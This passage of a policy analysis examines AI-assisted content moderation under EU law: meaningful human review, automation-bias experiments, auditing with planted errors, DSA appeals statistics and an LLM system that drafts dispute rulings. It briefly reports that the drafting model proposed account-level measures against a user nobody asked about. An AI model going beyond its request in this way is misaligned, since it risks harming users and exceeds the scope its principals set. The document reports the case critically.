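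The people who label the sample should not know what the model decided. If the audit tests whether the model applies the law correctly, they also have to be lawyers from the country concerned. The auditor should publish how often these lawyers agree, because even annotators with legal training can disagree widely, as Korre and colleagues found for Greek law.

An auditor also needs the removed posts and a log of the model, the wording of the rule and the person, if any, involved in each decision. But Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the party under audit can't prove that nothing is missing. The mismatches between the database and the transparency reports show that this problem is real, so an auditor would have to compare the log with an independent source, such as copies of the notices that users kept.

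EU law already gives outsiders some access to platforms. Very large platforms must undergo an independent audit every year and publish the result, and researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data. Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers in practice. The European Commission also runs a channel through which employees can report problems anonymously. An auditor could use these reports to decide which languages and types of content to sample first. The auditor would have to repeat the whole test each time the platform replaced its model.

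## Does a human reviewer correct the model?

For some posts, a person sees the model's verdict and can change it. EU law sets a standard for how much that person must do for the decision to count as partly human. In experiments, how much people actually do depends heavily on how the screen presents the verdict and what kind of mistake the model has made.

### What the law counts as human involvement

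Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly agrees.

A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally make the final decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and passed the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it accepts or refuses a customer.

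The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this reasoning to moderation in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, published for public consultation in September 2025. Under the guidelines, a removal still counts as solely automated if a person's involvement is not meaningful, or if the person draws strongly on the algorithm's recommendation. Article 22 would cover only removals that significantly affect the user, and the EDPB expects that some would. The GDPR may therefore forbid some first-line decisions that the DSA lets software make alone.

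Older EU guidance explains what "meaningful" requires. The Spanish regulator AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes the central passage, under which oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A Dutch draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), repeats the warning that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The test in the UK ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect or is only a rubber stamp.

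These standards translate into four conditions that an outsider could check.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to read the post, its context and the rule | Logged time per item, compared with the length of the material |
| Information | The notice, the thread and the text of the law, as well as the model's score | Inspection of the review screen |
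| Authority | Permission to overrule the model without being punished for it | Targets, instructions and the treatment of reviewers who often overrule |
| Actual corrections | The ability to catch the model's errors and leave its correct verdicts alone | Planted errors and blind second reviews |

Reviewers who are formally allowed to override a system may find it hard to do so. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could override the sorting, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Some researchers call such arrangements "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it decided alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

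### When the suggestion is wrong

Sekwenz and colleagues tested how a wrong suggestion affects people who report illegal posts under German law. They recruited 489 people on the online panel Prolific and excluded those who had technical problems or reported harmless posts, which left 450 participants in Germany. The participants used a mock social network whose reporting form copied Facebook's.

Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The illegal posts involved banned symbols (section 86a of the Criminal Code), public incitement to crime (section 111), incitement to hatred (section 130) or drug sales, and both of a participant's illegal posts came from the same category. For each illegal post, the participant had to choose the provision it broke, explain the choice and propose an action such as removal. Participants could earn a bonus for correct choices and good explanations.

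The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 150. One group had no AI. Another saw a single provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For both groups with AI, the assistance was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. Where it was wrong, the first design highlighted the wrong provision, and the second gave that same provision the strongest supporting arguments.

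| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, 69 of 150 people given the single suggestion still found the correct provision, compared with 111 of 150 who saw arguments. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. When the AI was right, the single-suggestion group did better by 4.7 points. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the two designs are equally good.

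People were most likely to go wrong when the AI suggested a plausible but wrong provision, such as section 111 for a post that broke section 130. They did better when the wrong provision was related but too broad, and best when it was irrelevant, such as the section on data forgery. The arguments also helped least against irrelevant provisions, which many people rejected anyway. A capable model is unlikely to classify hate speech as data forgery, so the errors that reach a reviewer will mostly be the kind that people in this experiment caught least often.

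The paper does not report how often the unaided group chose the correct provision, so readers cannot tell whether either design was better than no AI. If unaided people were right 80% of the time, the single suggestion would improve their accuracy only if the AI was right in at least 84% of cases. If they were right 70% of the time, the AI would need to be right in only 59% of cases.

The results on explanations do include the unaided group. Two trained annotators rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings do not support the abstract's claim that the single suggestion "can degrade" the quality of people's explanations compared with unaided reporting. On all four measures, the unaided group scored 0.05 to 0.15 points lower than the group with the single suggestion, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. The arguments did not reliably improve explanations either. A platform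 that adopted them might receive notices that cite the right section more often but are no better reasoned.

Sekwenz and colleagues also measured whether people chose severe actions, such as removal or suspension, when the AI suggested a provision that was too broad. With the single suggestion, 81.5% did, compared with 91.7% with arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers treat these choices as over-removal, but the posts were illegal, so removing them could often have been right.

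That design also limits what the experiment can show about first-line review. "Wrong" always meant the wrong provision for an illegal post, so the experiment did not test whether a person would overrule a model that had flagged a lawful post. The participants also played the role of users who send notices, whereas a platform's reviewer handles posts all day and has training in the rules.

### Errors that people can see and errors that need the rule

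A larger experiment used a different task but planted errors in a similar way. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emission figures in tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, a screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

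People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions, although these were on every screen. On one table, the suggestion was right for a reason that only somebody who knew the rules would recognise, and just 21% of people accepted it.

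A reviewer can easily see that a model has misread a name or judged the wrong post, but most legal errors are hard to spot without knowing the legal definitions. For example, to see that a model was wrong to flag the complaint about noisy Ruritanian neighbours, the reviewer has to know that German courts require more than "mere rejection and contempt". A reviewer who doesn't know this is likely to agree with the model, because the post is unpleasant and the verdict looks reasonable.

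*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what it did not flag. The report emphasises that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when they had to enter the right value themselves, and that people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors.

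The requirement to enter a value also made people less likely to reject correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall and was slightly higher in the simplest comparison (68% against 66%). Sceptics of AI were more accurate overall because they caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptical reviewers. If the model were wrong one time in 20, the same reviewers could easily do more harm than good.

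A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though the sum was small. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

### Professionals, and people in a hurry

Training does not remove the problem. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with machine recommendations. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The single suggestion in the German experiment also came with a short rationale.

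Employees may also share their employer's priorities. In experiments by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending followed unfair recommendations about as readily as fair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. Reviewers at a platform that fears fines more than complaints would probably be quicker to reverse a decision to leave a post up than a decision to remove one. Review would then make over-removal worse, even if it lowered the total number of errors.

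Only one of the experiments measured how AI advice affects the kind of work moderation staff do. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 participants judged real disputes between customers and merchants on the Chinese review site Dianping. Some judged alone, and others saw suggestions that the researchers labelled as coming from an AI. People who worked alone favoured the merchants in several ways. The suggestions reduced most of these biases but introduced or strengthened a few. However, the researchers had built high-quality suggestions from real moderators' judgments, so the experiment shows that good advice can improve decisions but not whether people would notice bad advice.

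Time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and others, in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. The EDPS reports a similar conclusion from aviation research, that operators under pressure tend not to look for information that contradicts the computer. A legal deadline of two or three hours pushes a platform towards automation, and the time pressure also makes its reviewers more likely to accept the model's mistakes.

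Published accounts of how long moderators spend on each item are vague. According to the EDPS, which relies on a 2020 article by Tarleton Gillespie, staff at subcontractors must assess a flagged item "within seconds", often without psychological support for the violent material they see. That description includes no average time or daily quota. For comparison, participants in the emissions experiment took about 55 seconds to check one number, and those in the German experiment took more than three minutes per report. Annotators who applied Greek, Italian and UK law to tweets needed about four minutes per tweet.

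A quota determines how much of this a reviewer can do. Someone who must clear 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each, about a seventh of the 204-second median in the German experiment. At the median pace, the reviewer would clear 141 items. Targets can also change what employees think their job is. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019, staff were responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume.

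Giving reviewers more time would not fully solve the problem. In the emissions experiment, people spent 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones, so many of them apparently did not notice anything that needed a closer look. After adjusting for other differences between participants, Beck and colleagues found that those who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

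### When review adds errors

A reviewer can repair a wrong verdict or spoil a correct one. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct rulings that the reviewer spoils. Then:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. Review lowers the total only if the errors it removes, e × d, outnumber the ones it adds, (1 − e) × f. That is the case when

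e > f / (d + f)

With the single suggestion in the German experiment, the reviewer corrects 46% of the model's errors (d) and overturns 13.3% of its correct answers (f). If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate is 0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.133, or about 15%, so review would triple the number of errors. Review would help only if the model were wrong in more than about 22% of cases. With the arguments, d is 74% and f is 18%, and the threshold is just under 20%.

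The table adds an invented specialist who corrects 80% of the model's errors and spoils 1% of its correct rulings.

| Model's error rate | After review with a single suggestion | After review with arguments | After review by the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 15.3% | 18.4% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 19.6% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 22.0% | 10.5% |

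When the model is accurate, the final error rate depends mostly on f. The specialist reduces a 5% error rate to 2% mainly because they rarely overturn correct rulings. If f rose from 1% to 5%, the final error rate would be 5.75%, slightly worse than with no review.

The figures for the German experiment describe lay users choosing among many provisions, so a platform should not apply them to its own staff. A reviewer who only has to say whether a post is legal gets the right answer by rejecting a wrong verdict, but someone choosing from a long list of provisions can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong one. The list also gives lay users more ways to abandon a correct answer. Professional reviewers who make yes-or-no decisions would probably have a much lower f, and perhaps a higher d.

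The experiment may make human review look better than it is, because the AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts, which gave attentive participants reason to distrust it. A reviewer who sees one error in 50 verdicts, after weeks of seeing almost none, is likely to be less watchful. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Reviewers may also lose skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which, after several months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours without it.

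The formula also assumes that a person sees every ruling, but many systems send reviewers only the posts that the model flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 notices, the model wrongly flagged 60 lawful posts and missed 400 illegal ones. Perfect reviewers who saw only the flagged posts could correct 60 of those 460 errors, or 13%. The 400 illegal posts would stay online without a reviewer seeing them.

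### Telling careful review from a rubber stamp

A low override rate can come from an accurate model or from reviewers who approve everything. The rate is e × d + (1 − e) × f, so very different values of e, d and f can give the same rate, as at these two invented platforms.

| | Accurate model, careful reviewers | Poor model, rubber-stamp review |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (e) | 1% | 10% |
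| Errors corrected (d) | 90% | 8% |
| Correct rulings spoiled (f) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Override rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Errors left after review | 0.2% | 9.4% |

A high override rate isn't good evidence that reviewers correct the model either. If reviewers behaved like the people in the German experiment who saw a single suggestion, and the model was wrong 5% of the time, they would change about 15% of its rulings, and 85% of those changes would be mistakes.

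Planting errors would distinguish the two platforms. The platform takes posts whose correct verdict it already knows, attaches a wrong verdict to some of them and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary queue. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The share of planted errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of d. It would be about 90% on the first platform and about 8% on the second. Bengio and colleagues mention a version of this for employers in general, called "reliance drills".

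Ten planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, because one who normally catches half of the errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tries. Measuring d for a whole team takes more planted errors. With 100, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points when d is near 50%. To measure f, the platform also has to plant correct verdicts, and it needs about 400 to measure a value near 1% to within one percentage point. At ten minutes per item, reviewers need 83 hours to check all 500 items.

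The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. If they are absurd, such as a holiday photograph marked as incitement, reviewers will catch them all and d will look misleadingly good. Close cases that lawyers have already decided make a better test. The platform also has to keep planted verdicts from affecting real users, and plant them rarely, because reviewers who expect planted errors will check more carefully than usual.

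Blind second review checks the reviewers without using invented errors. A second reviewer judges a random sample of the same posts without seeing the model's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose these blind reviewers make independent mistakes on 3% of posts. They would disagree with the accurate model on about 4% of posts and with the poor one on about 12%, while the reviewers who saw the verdicts changed 1% on both platforms. The larger gap on the platform with the poor model shows that its reviewers were following the model.

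When the blind reviewer and the model disagree about a post, either could be wrong, since lawyers also disagree with one another about hate speech. The platform therefore needs a small panel of experts to settle these posts. In a sample of 1,000 posts from the second platform, the panel would have to settle about 124, and the blind reviews would take 167 hours at ten minutes each.

Agreement between two reviewers is much weaker evidence that they are right if both have seen the model's verdict. Beck and colleagues warn that studies that measure quality by agreement may overestimate it when the same suggestions have influenced everyone. They also cite research showing that people who start from a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors than people who work alone, whose mistakes are more random. So if a model misreads a dialect, its reviewers may repeat the mistake against the same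 speakers.

### Designs that help, and what they cost

Showing arguments for several provisions is the design with the best direct evidence, but it added 32 seconds, or 16%, to the median time per report. For a burst of 12,000 notices, that would add about 107 hours of work. Whether the arguments are worth the extra time depends on how often the model is wrong. In the German experiment, people shown the arguments did better than people shown a single suggestion when the AI was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right. If both differences are real, the arguments give better results overall only when the model is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. Below that rate, having no human review may give better results than either design.

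Sekwenz and colleagues therefore suggest showing arguments selectively, for instance when the model's confidence is low or its choice conflicts with the user's. To illustrate how much this could matter using their figures, suppose a model is confident about 10,000 of the 12,000 notices and wrong on 2% of those, and unsure about the other 2,000 and wrong on 30%.

| Who reviews what, with arguments on screen | Errors left | Hours of review |
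|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 800 | 0 |
| People review the 2,000 uncertain notices | 608 | 131 |
| People review all 12,000 notices | 2,224 | 787 |

Trained reviewers would leave fewer errors in both of the lower rows, and if f were low enough, reviewing everything would be the most accurate option. The plan also fails if the model is confident when it is wrong, as the small Llama model often was in the Delft tests.

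A platform can also hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Bengio and colleagues report that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract the habit of fixating on the first suggestion. This gives up most of the time the model would have saved, because the reviewer has to read every post as if there were no model. It is practical for uncertain cases or a small random sample, but hardly for a whole burst of notices under a three-hour limit.

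Overruling the model should take as much effort as approving it. If approval takes one click but a reversal requires a new provision and a written reason, reviewers have an incentive to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes that difference, but at 30 seconds each it would add 100 hours to the review of 12,000 notices. For removals, some of that work is needed anyway, because the platform owes the author of a removed post an explanation. However, the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that making reversals easier would probably lead reviewers to change more correct verdicts too, so equal effort suits a model that is often wrong better than one that rarely is.

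Other measures take little of the reviewer's time but give up some control over the reviewers. A manager can stop using the override rate as a performance target, so that nobody fears standing out for disagreeing with the model. A platform can also give reviewers fewer items and judge them by how they handle planted cases instead of how many posts they clear. Both would raise the cost of each decision.

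## What appeals reveal about first decisions

Planted errors and blind second reviews happen only if a platform decides to run them, but users start appeals. A user may know something the first judge did not, such as what a joke meant. Platforms and outside bodies publish how often appeals succeed. That rate can be ten times the error rate of first decisions, or lower than it, though readers easily confuse the two.

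### From the statement of reasons to court

If a platform removes the comment about the loud, lazy Ruritanian neighbours, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the author a statement of reasons by the day the removal takes effect. The statement must include the ground for the decision, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the territory and duration of the restriction, and the ways to contest it. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, stops payments to its author or suspends an account.

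Article 20 then gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. A user whose notice the platform rejected has the same right. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the house rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be made solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify how much the person must do, so an employee can approve a model's recommendation, which risks automation bias. Small companies, with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover, are generally exempt from this duty and the duty described next.

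Under Article 21, the author can take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The author chooses the body, and the platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven such bodies existed in September 2026, all free to users.

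The author can also go to court at any stage. Only a court can force the platform to restore the comment, and in urgent cases it may order this provisionally. But few people will pay a lawyer over one comment.

The bodies differ in what they decide. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, decides whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, with reference to human rights, and turns away disputes about illegal content. It could hear the Ruritanian case if the platform had cited one of its own rules, but not if the platform had cited section 130. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened on 8 September, decides complaints about illegal content. The Appeals Centre's much larger record provides evidence about how platforms enforce their own rules, but almost none about how well anyone applied criminal law.

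### Routes in the United States and India

A platform that removes an image under the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not have to tell the person who posted it, hear an objection or restore the image if it is lawful. A news photographer who faces a false complaint therefore depends on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer. Under American copyright law, by contrast, someone whose video a platform removed after a complaint can send a counter-notice, and the platform must generally restore the video within 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court.

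India's rules have more steps. A large platform that removes a post on its own initiative for breaking the content rules must first notify the author and let them dispute the removal. Users can also complain to the platform's grievance officer and appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee within 30 days of the officer's decision. The committee aims to decide within another 30 days, and its orders bind the platform, unlike the decisions of an EU out-of-court body.

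These steps offer little when the platform removed a post under an official order, because the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it restores the post on its own authority. The user has to challenge the order in court, as the Congress youth wing and LiveLaw did. Users in India therefore have the weakest remedy when the state ordered the removal.

### What platforms and dispute bodies report

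The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes and finds that they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google dominate that total, and Google Search alone received 17.8 million complaints, so a change in one company's caseload can shift the average.

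The DSA also requires platforms to publish the median time they take to decide a complaint. This figure excludes the days or months a lawful post can spend offline before its author complains, and any delay in restoring it after the complaint succeeds.

The Commission reports over 1,800 out-of-court disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and says the out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. The largest detailed record is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

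| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Content removed | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

Reviewers overturned 1,006 of 1,433 decisions (70%) to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. They also overturned 45% of the removals for hate speech, though that figure is based on only 77 cases. Platforms therefore made mistakes in both directions, and most of the mistakes reviewers found were hateful posts left online.

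Appeals Centre Europe's newest figures cover October 2025 to September 2026. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes and an overturn rate of 74% where reviewers saw the content, up from 59%. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the 74% is based on nearly 5,000 decisions. If about 1,000 of those were scam cases with a rate of 86%, the rate for the rest was about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise.

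The overturn rate can't establish that first decisions became worse while Meta was handing review to language models. Neither the Commission nor the Appeals Centre separates first decisions made by software from those made by people, and the rate would also rise if users brought stronger cases.

### How a 5% error rate produces a 51% overturn rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 of them (5%) wrongly. If 2% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, they file 1,000 appeals. If 0.1% of the users whose posts were rightly removed appeal, they file 950. An appeal judge who never errs will then reverse 1,000 of the 1,950 appealed decisions, or about 51%, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

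With e for the error rate, a_w for the share of wrongly treated users who appeal and a_r for the share of rightly treated users who appeal:

overturn rate = e × a_w / [e × a_w + (1 − e) × a_r]

The result depends on the ratio of a_w to a_r, which is 20 in the example. Published reports do not include that ratio, because a platform would need to know which removals were wrong, including those nobody contested, to calculate it. The table shows the error rate implied by three published overturn rates at different ratios, again assuming a perfect appeal judge.

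| How much likelier wrongly treated users are to appeal | Overturn rate of 30% | Overturn rate of 52% | Overturn rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% | 68% | 82% |
| Equally likely | 30% | 52% | 70% |
| 5 times | 8% | 18% | 32% |
| 20 times | 2% | 5% | 10% |

People who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, but they may not appeal at a higher rate than people who did. Spammers and scammers have money at stake and may contest every decision, while an innocent user may just post something else. The DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently file plainly unfounded ones, which suggests that legislators expected many such complaints.

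heise online's *50 million times right* reads the Commission's 30% as showing that a significant part of what moderation systems flag is legitimate. That holds for the posts whose authors complained. For all flagged posts, 30% would be the error rate only if wrongly and rightly treated users were equally likely to appeal.

The overturn rate can also change while first decisions stay the same. If the platform in the example makes its appeal button easier to find and 0.4% of the rightly treated users now appeal, those users file 3,800 appeals instead of 950. The overturn rate drops from 51% to 21%, and the platform could present this as progress.

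The number of reversals is more informative than the reversal rate. If most of the 50 million reversals were deserved, platforms made tens of millions of wrong decisions in two years, whatever the reversal rate. That is a minimum, because it leaves out wrong decisions that were never reversed. In the example, 1,000 successful appeals reverse 2% of the 50,000 wrongful removals, and the other 49,000 posts stay down.

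### Who appeals

Little is known about the people who appeal. The Appeals Centre reports the most eligible disputes from France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Germany. Relative to population, the order is Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia. These rankings probably reflect the activity of organised complainants more than where platforms make mistakes. The Belgian group MDI Global and the Slovak association digiQ send the centre large numbers of disputes about hate speech.

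These two groups and NEVER AGAIN, a Polish association, account for over 1,000 of the disputes in which reviewers saw content that a platform had left up. The centre overturned 68% of those decisions, and 84% of the ones digiQ contested. Such organisations know the rules and choose their cases, partly to document patterns. Their success is good evidence that platforms leave up clear violations in Slovak and Polish, but it doesn't show what share of all rejected notices in those languages should have been accepted.

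Users must also know that this option exists and fill in a form in one of seven languages. The centre complains that platforms do too little to tell people about dispute bodies. It publishes no figures on dialect, age or income, so its report doesn't show whether the speakers whose posts a model misreads most often are also the least likely to contest the decision.

Fees also affect who appeals. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game in which players acting as platforms moderated content and an outside judge could review their decisions. Those players became more accurate. Sullivan and colleagues point out that the judge's ruling was binding and the complainant paid a noticeable fee, which the platform refunded only if the complaint succeeded. The final DSA made outside rulings non-binding and allowed only a small fee. Competition then pushed the fee to zero.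 The Appeals Centre announced a charge of €5 but never collected it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality, and they call for empirical study. They write from an industry partnership that runs a working group of platforms, and platforms pay the bodies' costs. Their point about the experiment is still sound, because its result does not apply to a free, non-binding procedure. A fee would raise the overturn rate by discouraging weak complaints, but it would also discourage a student with a good complaint about a post that earned no money.

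### Evidence that never arrives

Platforms also influence the record, because they supply the evidence. Once a post is no longer public, the out-of-court body can see it only if the platform hands it over. If the Appeals Centre hears nothing from the platform within 30 days, it may issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the post. It made 7,378 such decisions in the year to March 2026, or 72% of the total. Counting them as overturned would raise its overall overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

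On removals, reviewers saw the content in 591 of nearly 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 306. The true overturn rate would be about 17% if the platforms had been right in every case they did not document, and about 84% if they had been wrong in all of them. The published rate of 52% relies on the missing cases resembling the others. They may not, since a platform has less reason to look for a post that would show its decision was wrong.

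The gap is widest for suspended accounts. Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the centre decided fewer than 150 after seeing the relevant content. According to the centre, some platforms said they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. A user who has lost an account usually gets a default decision that the platform can ignore.

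YouTube said it was withholding content because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, Black Belt News Network reported in October 2025. YouTube and the centre later signed an agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. But between October 2025 and September 2026, the centre received only two of the more than 850 pieces of content it requested from Google.

Platforms often fail to carry out decisions that favour the complainant. After more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three anti-hate groups, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to publish the share of out-of-court decisions they implement, but the centre still reports poor visibility of implementation. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written by outside experts,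 describes the system as operational but lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

### Speech that can't wait

In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre took 65 days on average to decide, and it has since cut about two weeks from that. Users usually complain to the platform first, which adds time. The DSA does not require a platform to restore a post during an appeal.

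The half-lives from the study of Twitter and Instagram allow a rough estimate of the loss, assuming that people's interest keeps fading while a post is invisible. An Instagram post with a half-life of 20 hours that is removed an hour after publication loses about 10% of its total engagement if it returns after three hours, and about 55% if it returns after a day. If it returns after 65 days, it loses 97%, which is everything it would have gained after its first hour. A Twitter post that disappears after ten minutes and returns three hours later loses about three-quarters of its engagement, or nearly all it had left.

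An appeal is therefore almost useless for a call to tomorrow's demonstration or a correction on the eve of an election. By the next hearing in the Congress youth wing's case, some of its posts will have been blocked for almost four months. Delay also harms people who want content removed. In March 2026 a non-profit group disputed Meta's decisions to leave up hundreds of racist comments about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments were still on Instagram.

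Appeals work better for content and accounts that keep their value while offline. A Czech photographer complained to the centre in December 2025 after Facebook removed their artistic nude, and Meta restored the picture in March. A portfolio photograph can still be useful after three months offline. An account can too, although someone who earns a living from it will suffer in the meantime. The centre also gets the least evidence in disputes over account suspensions.

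Appeals could improve later first decisions even when they come too late for the user. Each justified reversal is a corrected example that a platform can use to rewrite a prompt or train a model. But these examples come only from people who appeal. If speakers of a dialect rarely do, the model will keep making the same mistakes with their posts.

### Language models that draft the ruling

Out-of-court bodies decide few disputes compared with the number they could receive. Gradoni and Magnini estimate that Europe could produce roughly 1.6 million disputes a year, but they call the figure speculative because they extrapolated it from submissions to Meta's Oversight Board. The Appeals Centre decided about 2,900 disputes on the merits in the year to March 2026. At one hour per case, 1.6 million disputes would keep about 1,000 people busy full-time. If a model's draft cut the time per case to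 15 minutes, about 250 people would be enough.

The Orthos system drafts two opposing rulings on each dispute for a human adjudicator. It was tested on 45 disputes over removals, refusals to remove and suspensions, all from User Rights, a body that Germany certified in August 2024. An AI tool first condensed each published case into a short statement of facts. GPT-5.2, now several versions old, then drafted the rulings using this statement, its instructions, an explanation of the out-of-court procedure, a summary of European case law on free expression and one sample ruling.

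One of the two researchers scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Ruling for the user | Ruling for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the facts | 4.96 | 4.58 |
| Understanding of context | 4.62 | 4.44 |
| Proportionality reasoning | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.91 | 3.51 |
| Suitable tone | 3.82 | 3.69 |

Only the gap in persuasiveness was statistically reliable. Gradoni and Magnini suggest that users often had the better case, because platforms decide in bulk and overlook context. They may be right, but the disputes don't show how often platforms are wrong, because users chose which ones to pursue and User Rights chose which ones to publish.

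The drafts contained some good legal work. In a case about a post saying that a public figure's head "must roll", the ruling for the user read the phrase as an idiom for demanding accountability, while the ruling for the platform relied on its violent literal meaning. The model also recognised extremist number codes that the researcher who scored it did not know.

The model did badly when one side had no case. A platform had removed a transsexual user's photograph of themselves under its rules on violence and dangerous organisations, although the photograph had no text or symbols. The model still wrote a strained defence of the removal, because its instructions required one. In another dispute, where a user wanted a single post taken down, the model suggested that the platform also consider measures against the author's account.

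The scores measure how well the drafts read as rulings. Gradoni and Magnini did not compare the drafts with the decisions User Rights had reached. The model also started from established facts, whereas a real dispute settlement body often has to work without seeing the post. Writing rulings faster would not have helped with the 7,378 disputes in which the Appeals Centre received nothing to judge.

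The German reporting experiment suggests that two opposing drafts are probably safer than one. But a model that can write a respectable defence of almost any removal also makes it easy for a platform to reject complaints with polished reasons, which would satisfy the duty to explain without anyone reconsidering the post.

### When the appeal repeats the mistake

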